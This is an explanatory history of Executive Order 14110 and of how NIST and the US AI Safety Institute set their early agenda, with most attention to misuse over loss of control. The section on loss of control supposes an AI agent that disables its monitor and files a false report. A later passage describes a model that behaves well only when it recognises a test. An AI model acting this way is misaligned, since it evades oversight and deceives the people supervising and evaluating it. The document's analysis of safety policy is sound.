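# Executive Order 14110, NIST and the first agenda of the US AI Safety Institute

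## The order, the standards agency and the new institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order set more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Much of the technical work on safety went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. Two days after the signing, Commerce announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to help with that work. The institute's early output dealt mostly with the risk of people deliberately using AI models to do harm.

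### What the president could order

An executive order is a written instruction, usually to the president's own officials. As Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service primer, it has the force of law only where it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. No president can use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Orders are also easy to undo. In one example from the service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), policy went back and forth for seventeen years. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton dropped the requirement, George W. Bush brought it back, and Barack Obama dropped it again.

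Biden could therefore tell NIST to write guidance by a certain date, but the order could not fund the extra work or bind his successor. It also did not make NIST a regulator. To require AI developers to report on their most powerful models, the administration relied on an older statute, the Defense Production Act, and gave the job to a different Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Department of Commerce explained on the day of the signing that NIST would be responsible for standards and test environments.

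### NIST and its risk framework

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American industry was relying on second-rate measurement that lagged behind Britain's and Germany's, according to NIST's own history. The agency still maintains the national standards of measurement, runs laboratories, and advises on subjects ranging from computer security to the strength of buildings. It does not license products or fine the companies that make them.

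NIST's *Documentary Standards* gives an example of how the agency gets results without such powers. After the Champlain Towers South apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, NIST investigated the cause in order to recommend safer practice. NIST does not write the building code, but private bodies such as the International Code Council may turn its recommendations into a code, and state legislatures often write such codes into law. NIST issues some standards of its own, notably for government computer systems, but most of what it publishes is voluntary advice. It works by bringing interested parties together to reach agreement, and nearly 570 of its technical staff take part in more than 300 standards organisations.

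The drawbacks of this approach for AI are that NIST can examine a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees, and that it drafts its guidance in consultation with the firms whose products the guidance covers. The benefit is that those firms have less reason to fight an agency that cannot punish them and more reason to share information with it.

Resources were tight from the start. In January 2024 NIST had about 3,400 staff and a total budget of just over $1.6 billion, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024). Its budget request for that fiscal year set aside $5 million for AI research. Heather West of the law firm Venable told Nextgov/FCW that the constraints would "become very clear at some point", and four senators asked for another $10 million to get the institute started. Its successor still runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what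 its British counterpart gets, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An agency with so few resources has to leave some work undone, but scarcity alone does not explain which work it leaves.

NIST had published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, nine months before the order. Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, in any sector. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank that wants a model to screen loan applications governs by deciding who answers for the model and what the rules are. It maps by working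 out what the model is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. It measures by testing the model, for instance by comparing error rates across groups of applicants. It manages by acting on the results, which could mean adjusting the model, limiting its use or withdrawing it. Governing is part of the other three functions, and the whole cycle repeats as the model and its surroundings change.

Two features of the framework bear on the institute's later work. First, NIST did not specify how much risk is too much, so organisations have to take their limits from the law, their industry or their own judgement. Second, NIST warned that poorly defined risks are hard to measure, and that failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is low. It advised organisations to start with their most significant risks and record the ones they cannot measure. The method therefore has a place, at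 least on paper, for dangers without a ready-made test, though it is unclear whether a small staff with deadlines would put much effort into them.

### The institute and its consortium

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on 1 November 2023 at Britain's international AI Safety Summit. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, which summarised her speech, it would evaluate "known and emerging risks" of the most advanced models. The Department of Commerce (2023) gave it a wider brief the same day. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could test models. It would also work with similar bodies abroad, beginning with the UK's AI Safety Institute.

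The institute was thus a way to do jobs that the order had already given to Commerce. It was part of NIST, which led it. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Tabassi had been NIST's federal AI standards coordinator, and she brought the agency's working habits to one of the institute's two most senior posts. The institute had no more power than NIST to make a company hand over a model.

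NIST built a consortium of outside organisations around the institute, which NIST (2023) described as a "core element" of the new body. A company, university, charity or public agency wrote to say what it could offer, such as expertise, data, models or laboratory space, and then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. NIST took qualified applicants in the order they applied. The consortium had more than 200 members at its launch, according to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, and by October 2024 it had about 280.

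The consortium's purpose was to build what NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) called "a new measurement science" for AI. Its nine tasks were mostly practical. Members would help write guidelines for industry, build benchmarks for harmful capabilities, set up test environments and develop methods of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. They would also work on authenticating digital content and on the skills that AI workers need. The list includes no particular danger, such as biological weapons, hacking or systems that escape human control, which is striking given what came later. When NIST invited partners to join, it had not yet publicly committed the consortium to any one hazard, and the benchmarks could in principle have covered all three.

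### Misuse, accident and loss of control

People use "AI safety" for several different problems, and the institute's choices make little sense until these are apart.

Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, a person without scientific training might ask a model how to make a nerve agent and get step-by-step instructions. The harm comes from both the user's intention and the model's ability, so defences aim to keep dangerous help from people who want it, such as by training the model to refuse.

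An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses, the model gets a child's dose wrong, and a tired nurse does not catch it. The remedies come from ordinary engineering: better testing, monitoring, and a person who can step in. NIST's framework already covered such accidents, and its safety advice includes real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour.

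Loss of control means that last remedy no longer works. Suppose a company gives a long programming job to an AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps. The agent switches off the monitoring software that would have interrupted it, then files a false report. The people in charge still have formal authority over the agent, but they no longer know what it is doing, or can no longer stop it. A shutdown switch helps only if somebody knows to press it and the system has not bypassed it. In 2023 many people considered this worry speculative. By September 2026, after what the Associated Press called alarming reports of systems eluding their makers' control, Trump was asking the leading AI companies to police themselves.

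These categories can overlap. A criminal might instruct a model to hide its activity from the company that runs it, which would be both misuse and a failure of oversight. An agent might disable a monitor because of a programming error, which would start as an accident. The distinction is still useful because each kind of risk calls for a different test. Evaluators study misuse by measuring how much a model can help a determined person, and accidents by measuring how often it fails in normal use. To study loss of control, they have to find out what a model does when its own behaviour works against the people supervising it, and a model that can deceive its supervisors may also be able to deceive the evaluators.

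### From the order to the second renaming

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| 1 November 2023 | Raimondo announces the institute |
| 21 May 2024 | Commerce releases the institute's strategic vision |
| July 2024 | The institute publishes its first guidance, a draft on misuse risk known as AI 800-1 |
| August 2024 | The institute signs testing and research agreements with two leading AI developers |
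| January 2025 | The institute publishes a second draft of AI 800-1; Trump revokes the order on 20 January |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | The centre becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The institute did most of its public work under the order between May 2024 and January 2025. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the three broad goals of the institute's strategic vision: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices and supporting the institutions around it. The institute's agreements with companies mattered more in practice, because it had no legal powers and could access unreleased models only with the companies' consent. At the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce's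 *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported one completed test of a model before its public release.

The new names are a rough guide to the politics. The institute's name lost the word "safety" in 2025, and NIST removed it from the consortium's name the following year, as MeriTalk's *NIST renames AI consortium, seeks new members* reported. The words "super intelligence" reflect an order by Trump to rename AI across the government. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, traced the order's effects on NASA.

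### Three dangers in the definition, two in the work

Much of the order's safety programme concerned the "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or concealment.

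The definition does not rank these dangers, and any one of them is enough to bring a model within it. The institute's early work gave most of its attention to weapons and cyberattacks, the two dangers that begin with a malicious person, and little to the evasion of human control. Its first guidance had "misuse" in the title, and in October 2024 the institute asked the public for information about AI models for chemistry and biology.

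The most obvious explanation is that the order and NIST together determined the agenda. The president's staff assigned specific tasks for some dangers and not others, and NIST, as a measurement agency, started with what it could measure. That may be right, but other causes would have produced much the same agenda. The government had worked on weapons and computer security for decades and had little comparable experience with deceptive machines. The models of 2024 may also have looked too weak to escape human control. Trump's revocation of the order helps distinguish some of these explanations, because if the order kept the agenda in place, the agenda should have changed once the order was gone.

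## Reading the order: which risks it named and which jobs it assigned

Section 4 of the order, which assigns the safety work, repeatedly mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks. None of its tasks mentions evasion of human control, but the wording left NIST free to study loss of control.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that meets several conditions at once. It must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of the data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It must be usable in a wide range of contexts, and it must be good at seriously dangerous tasks or easy to modify so that it is.

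The three examples that follow are introduced by "such as", so they illustrate the definition without limiting it. A model that could rig financial markets badly enough to threaten the national economy would qualify without matching any of them.

The third example covers a model that performs well at tasks "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight", but it does not specify who does the evading. The natural reading is that the model deceives the people in charge of it, but the words would also fit a trader who uses a model to hide losses from a regulator. The drafters probably had misuse in mind when they wrote the sentence after the examples, under which a model still counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. This suits weapons and hacking, where a user does the harm. It fits poorly with a model that deceives its own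 developer, because no user need be trying to exploit anything.

In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes on the text, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called loss of control and the other two dangers "somewhat speculative", with early signs of each in the best models of the day. People often explain the neglect of loss of control by saying it was speculative in 2023, but by Scharre's account the other two dangers were too.

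### The jobs for NIST and the Energy Department

Section 4.1(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce a set of guidelines. NIST had to supplement its AI Risk Management Framework with a companion on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. It also had to write a companion to its guidance on secure software development, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Its third task was to launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity".

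NIST's other main job was to write guidance to help developers carry out red-teaming, including guidelines for assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. It was also to help provide test environments, working with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

Only the benchmark task names particular dangers, and it introduces them with "such as", which makes them examples. The text therefore allowed NIST to add a benchmark for deceptive behaviour. The red-teaming task gave NIST even better grounds to test models for deception, because it concerns the safety of dual-use foundation models, which the order defines partly by their capacity to evade human control.

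But examples do influence a small staff on a deadline. Critics could accuse NIST of failing to do its job if it produced a benchmark only for deception, but not if it produced benchmarks for biology and hacking. The wording therefore gave NIST a good reason to start with biology and cybersecurity, though it does not explain why NIST would have stopped there.

Section 4.4 gave NIST another biological assignment. Companies sell synthetic DNA and RNA to laboratories, and a customer could in principle order the genetic material of a dangerous virus. The order gave NIST 180 days to begin working with industry on specifications for screening these purchases, secure handling of databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to check that the screening works. Section 4 contains no comparable technical project on loss of control.

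The Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, got a more specific assignment than NIST. Section 4.1(b) gave it 270 days to develop a plan for tools to test whether a model's output could pose, at a minimum, nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, so the order also covered dangers that no one had yet demonstrated. It could have required the same kind of forward-looking assessment for deception.

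The order also assigned related work to other departments. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Both departments had to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

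### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring information from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model. The company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process, who owned the model's weights (its learned parameters), how it kept them secure, and the results of red-team tests.

Those tests were to follow NIST's guidance, which did not exist yet. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

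- help for non-state groups in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

Self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, is a loss-of-control worry because people cannot shut down copies they do not know about. It differs from the deception in section 3(k), because a model might copy itself openly or deceive its supervisors without copying itself.

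The duty to report on self-replication was narrow. It applied to companies and gave NIST no task, and a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to send. The list was also temporary. Once NIST issued its guidance, companies would report on tests based on that guidance. If NIST left self-replication out, companies could stop reporting on it, so NIST's choice of subjects would have affected what the government learned as well as what it advised. The government could do little with the reports anyway. Scharre pointed out in the CNAS notes that the order had no provision for cases where officials thought a company's safety measures inadequate, and no company needed approval before releasing a model.

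The table sets the main risks against the clauses that mention them.

| Risk | Definition, 3(k) | Interim company reports, 4.2(a) | Assignment to NIST, 4.1(a) and 4.4 | Assignment to another department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes: benchmarks, DNA screening | Energy, Homeland Security, Defense |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Not by name | Energy (chemical and nuclear), Homeland Security (all) |
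| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes: benchmarks | Defense, Homeland Security |
| Threats to critical infrastructure | No | No | Not by name | Energy, Homeland Security |
| Influencing events through software or tools | No | Yes | Not by name | None by name |
| Evasion of human control | Yes | Self-replication only | Not by name | None by name |

NIST's list omitted loss of control, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. The Energy Department and Homeland Security were handling the weapons risks, but there was no other department to take up loss of control if NIST did not.

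### Where the wording came from

The four subjects in the reporting duty closely resemble a list that AI companies had accepted three months before the order. In July 2023, seven leading companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The signatories promised to test their major new models for five things: biological, chemical and radiological risks; the ability to find and exploit software flaws; the effects of using tools, including control of physical systems; the capacity to "self-replicate"; and societal risks such as bias.

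The order's list repeats this one without the last item, in the same sequence and with some of the same phrases. The drafters narrowed the weapons item to biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. They left out bias here, though other parts of the order deal with discrimination at length. Because the lists are so similar, the drafters very probably worked from the commitments, which helps explain why the duty was so mild. The companies had already promised to run these tests, and the order required them to share the results.

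The definition in section 3(k) probably draws on a different source, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed rules for highly capable models that could threaten public safety. The white paper had 24 authors, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: allowing a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive and individually tailored disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception and obfuscation. The order keeps three of these in the same sequence, adding radiological and nuclear weapons to the first, and leaves out disinformation.

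The order changed "evading" in the last example to "permitting the evasion", which left the text vague about who evades whom. Anderljung and colleagues plainly meant that the model would do the evading, and they warned that systems able and inclined to deceive their users could be extremely hard to control.

Shared wording does not prove that anyone copied this paper, since both texts could draw on an earlier one. Politico also reported in December 2023 that another outside organisation, RAND, which often does research for the US government, had helped to draft the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised the report and linked RAND's role to the reporting requirements. The following September, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to RAND demanding an explanation. He cited Politico's account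 that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, and added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had given Congress. RAND's spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. The senator's letter is partisan, and in it he also accuses the administration of using AI policy to censor Americans. None of this evidence establishes who wrote which clause.

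The history suggests how the imbalance could have arisen. The language on self-replication and human control probably came from companies and AI researchers outside government. Biology and hacking also had outside advocates, but the drafters could assign work on them to federal departments that already had laboratories, experts and programmes. Bill Drexel, another CNAS analyst, noted that biological security was already a major concern of industry and government leaders. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had told a Senate committee that AI tools might greatly accelerate bioweapons efforts within two or three years.

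### The computing thresholds

Commerce needed a test that companies could apply before training began, because it could not survey every company whose model might turn out to be dangerous. Section 4.2(b) told the department to define and update the technical conditions for reporting, and supplied interim numbers until it did. These numbers determined which companies had to report but did not limit which models NIST could study.

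A model was subject to reporting if its training used more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication or an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A computing cluster (a group of linked machines) was also subject to reporting if it sat in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

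Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster that just met the definition would reach the model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. CNAS estimated that such a cluster would hold around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023 and run at about 30% of its maximum. At that rate, it would reach the model threshold in roughly 40 days and the biological threshold in under an hour. Fifty of its chips would reach the biological threshold in roughly 40 days, so a fairly small laboratory could do it.

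A rule of thumb converts the threshold into the size of a model. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, making two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

operations. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 is almost exactly 10^26. A model with a tenth as many parameters would need ten times as many tokens.

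According to CNAS, administration officials said they chose 10^26 operations to cover future systems but not existing ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to leaked information. CNAS estimated that the computing used for large models was doubling about every ten months, so a fivefold rise would take just under two years. The voluntary commitments had set a similar threshold without a number. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones more powerful overall than GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

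Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same threshold, 10^26 operations, in an appendix. They liked a computing threshold because it is simple and objective, and companies can tell in advance whether they will cross it. They estimated that the computing alone would cost nearly $100 million or more, so any company that crossed the threshold could probably afford the paperwork. They also recognized the main weakness. As training methods improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model, so dangerous models become more likely to fall below a fixed threshold. One remedy they suggested was to lower the threshold over time by formula.

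Later events have supported them. In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Willison's blog (2025). In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, that figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Because the disclosure said only "most", the largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

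IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. That threshold is half the leaked estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, a model that Biden's officials had meant to leave out. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do.

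At the interim threshold, the order's reporting duty would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026. The threshold might have changed, though, because Commerce had instructions to update the conditions regularly. Reporting on computing clusters would also have continued, however efficient the models became.

### Models at the edge of the definition

Training a specialised model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of genetic sequences would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which puts it over the biological threshold. Yet the model would not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k), because it has fewer than the required tens of billions of parameters and does only one kind of work. Section 4.2(b) therefore brings in a model that does not fit the term used in section 4.2(a), which covers companies developing potential dual-use foundation models.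 Tim Fist, who worked on both the CNAS notes and *Frontier AI Regulation*, still thought the lower threshold sensible, because narrow biological models are a fairly clear route to serious harm in the near term.

Some dangerous models would fall outside both clauses. Anderljung and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The lower threshold would not apply to such a system, because it learns from chemical compounds and not mainly from biological sequences, and it is far too specialised to meet the main definition. The white paper deliberately left out narrow models on the view that they needed their own rules. The institute, however, did not limit itself to models that met the definition. When it sought public comment on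 chemical and biological models in October 2024, it asked largely about narrow models like this one.

A general-purpose model that refuses dangerous requests still meets the definition, because the definition covers what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The reason, Scharre explained in the CNAS notes, is that a company might spend tens of millions of dollars training a model, and someone else could then train away its refusals for a few hundred dollars. A developer who had kept all dangerous biology out of the training data would have a better argument for exclusion, as long as nobody could easily teach it to the model afterward.

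Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it cheaply, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model makes no exception for open-weight models. Section 4.6 recognised both their benefits to innovation and the danger that people would remove their safeguards, and gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, did this work and recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use foundation models to test before their developers release the weights. Open weights also complicate a computing threshold, because one company could release a model just below the threshold and another could train it further until the total computation exceeded it.

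### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before the Commerce Department's first deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models. The survey collected information at a single point in time, but the order required it on an ongoing basis. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

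Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either in the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions about training, security, ownership of weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would keep confirming for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. The bureau would treat the answers as confidential.

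The proposal kept the main threshold but changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Biological models would have a separate survey. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the paperwork would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

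Because the bureau was relying on the Defense Production Act, it had to justify the reports by the needs of national defence. It argued that military suppliers would build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether enemies might use them to develop weapons. This explanation includes self-replication, in the same list of four test subjects as in the order. The rule itself would have required the bureau to ask about "relevant AI red-team testing" and other information on safety, reliability and national security, without naming self-replication. The bureau could have asked about self-replication under either heading, but the list of topics did not require it to.

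Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order the following January. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act unchanged. The Congressional Research Service found tasks similar to some of the order's in Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" and seeks early government oversight of them for national security. Participation is voluntary, and developers do not need a licence or advance clearance.

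## How NIST turns an assignment into guidance

The order let NIST choose many of the subjects its guidance would cover, so the agency's process for writing guidance mattered a lot. NIST usually asks the public for information, publishes a draft, invites objections and revises. The order allowed 270 days for most of the work. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, called this "an aggressive timeline" in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. NIST had taken thirteen months to develop a single document, the AI Risk Management Framework, from concept paper to final version.

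### From request to final text

NIST began with a request for information (NIST, 2023), a public notice inviting comments from anyone with relevant knowledge. It published the notice on 21 December 2023 and accepted comments until 2 February 2024. The notice covered generative AI, benchmarks for harmful capabilities, red-teaming, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI) and international standards. NIST dealt with DNA screening separately, and in February 2024 it signed an agreement with a nonprofit research consortium to develop safety tools for synthetic biology.

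NIST listed more than 240 comments in reply, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the American Bankers Association, a nurses' union, a group of twenty states and dozens of individuals. Several organisations that worry about extreme risks also commented, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A lack of comments from people concerned about loss of control therefore would not explain any neglect of the subject by NIST.

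The agency then released four drafts on 29 April 2024: the companion on generative AI, the companion on secure software, a report on synthetic content and a plan for work on international standards. The comment period closed in June. According to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the agency published final versions of three documents on 26 July, 270 days after Biden signed the order. The final synthetic content report followed on 20 November.

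| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request | 30 October to 21 December 2023 | 52 |
| Collecting answers | 21 December 2023 to 2 February 2024 | 43 |
| Reading the answers and writing drafts | 2 February to 29 April 2024 | 87 |
| Public comment and revision | 29 April to 26 July 2024 | 88 |

The institute's own guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, was at an earlier stage. Its first draft came out on the same day in July, with 45 days for comment. Kelly told CSIS that the government had not missed any deadline under the order, which is true if a first draft is enough to meet a deadline for guidelines.

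### What each step favours

People who already have a method have an advantage in responding to a request for information. NIST asked for material that was "specific and actionable", and on every topic it asked what a tool or practice would cost and how easy it would be to adopt. A laboratory that has tested models on a series of hacking exercises can submit the exercises, the scores and the costs, while someone who fears that future models will deceive their supervisors may have a good argument but no method or results to submit.

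The rules also kept out some evidence. NIST put comments on the public record and refused to accept any in confidence. A company that had seen worrying behaviour in an unreleased model therefore couldn't report it without also telling its competitors and the press. The same was true of biological and cyber risks, but government departments with classified expertise in those fields had other ways to learn about them.

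NIST's questions gave more attention to some risks than others. Under benchmarks, it listed risks and impacts for which it wanted "rigorous measurement approaches", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help for hackers, bias, unfairness, and the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems. The list did not mention evasion of human control, although the order had named it less than two months earlier in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST said the list was not exhaustive, and a commenter could have raised deception under tool use or safety in general.

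On its web page about the order, NIST described the benchmark task as concerning capabilities that "could cause harm". In the request, it wrote of capabilities and limitations through which AI "could be used to cause harm", which implies a user. The wording suggests that the staff who wrote the request were picturing a person using AI as a tool. This is weak evidence, especially as the same list includes unreliable systems, which can do damage without anyone intending it.

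Once NIST publishes a draft, most readers comment on what it contains, and anyone who wants to add a missing risk has to argue for it and preferably supply the text. Companies can pay people to do this, and they have an interest in pointing out advice that would be expensive to follow. NIST has reason to listen, because voluntary guidance has no effect if developers ignore it. Kelly told CSIS that broad adoption was "really why we exist".

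This pressure makes it hard to recommend anything that developers could not carry out with existing methods. In 2024, that included much of what one would want to recommend about loss of control. The pressure need not make guidance weak, though, because a developer may welcome a demanding test if its rivals use the same one and customers trust the result.

### A measurement agency's idea of evidence

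In November 2023 NIST held a workshop for organisations interested in joining the institute's consortium. In their slides, *A USAISI Workshop*, Tabassi and Taylor offered NIST's biotechnology consortia as models for the new one. One of these, Genome in a Bottle, provides thoroughly characterised human genomes as benchmarks. A laboratory can sequence one of these genomes and compare its result with the accepted answer. If two laboratories disagree, they can find out which is wrong. The benchmarks also give a doctor who orders a genetic test some idea of how far to trust it.

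The equivalent for AI would be a quantity that everyone defines in the same way and a test that gives roughly the same result no matter who runs it. Tests of hacking ability come fairly close. Evaluators can give a model a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into, and another team can repeat the test with the same programs. People can then agree on the score, though they may still dispute what it means for real attacks.

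Evasion of oversight is much harder to measure in this way. Suppose evaluators run *n* independent trials in which a model could try to disable a monitor, and it never tries. If its true rate of attempts is *p*, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such trials, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the model tries to disable the monitor in fewer than about three cases in a thousand.

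The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the trials as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts would pass all thousand trials, and running a million more would not expose the problem. The assumption becomes less safe as models become more capable. NIST's reference materials don't have a comparable problem, because a genome does not change when a laboratory examines it.

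NIST had a reason to take up biology, and it did so even though the risk was hard to measure and had no agreed test. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help and see how many succeed, so evaluators have to rely on substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. In December 2024 the consortium was still working out how to assess capability, describe threats and design evaluations for chemical and biological misuse, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

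### The consortium's working groups

The consortium was meant to supply expertise that NIST lacked, and its working groups operated while NIST drafted its guidance. At the November workshop, NIST proposed four groups, on generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating capabilities, and society and technology. By June 2024 there were five. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a presentation to NIST's outside advisory committee, listed them as risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security.

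Society and technology was no longer on the list, and red-teaming had moved out of the evaluation group into a group of its own. The new arrangement closely followed the order's assignments, and Tabassi's slides said the groups were meant to "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the order. This directly links the order's text to the way the work was organised, but it leaves open what each group would study, since a group on capability evaluations could have spent its time on deception.

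The institute made narrower choices that summer. Kelly told CSIS in July that it had just set up task forces within the consortium on biosecurity, on safeguards and other ways of reducing risk, and on adoption of the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI companion. When the consortium's members, by then more than 290, first met in person in December, the main presentations covered the same areas. One was about evaluating chemical and biological misuse, another was about safeguards against deliberate misuse, and a third presented a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily on how they manage risk. NIST's account of the meeting mentions no work on models that escape control.

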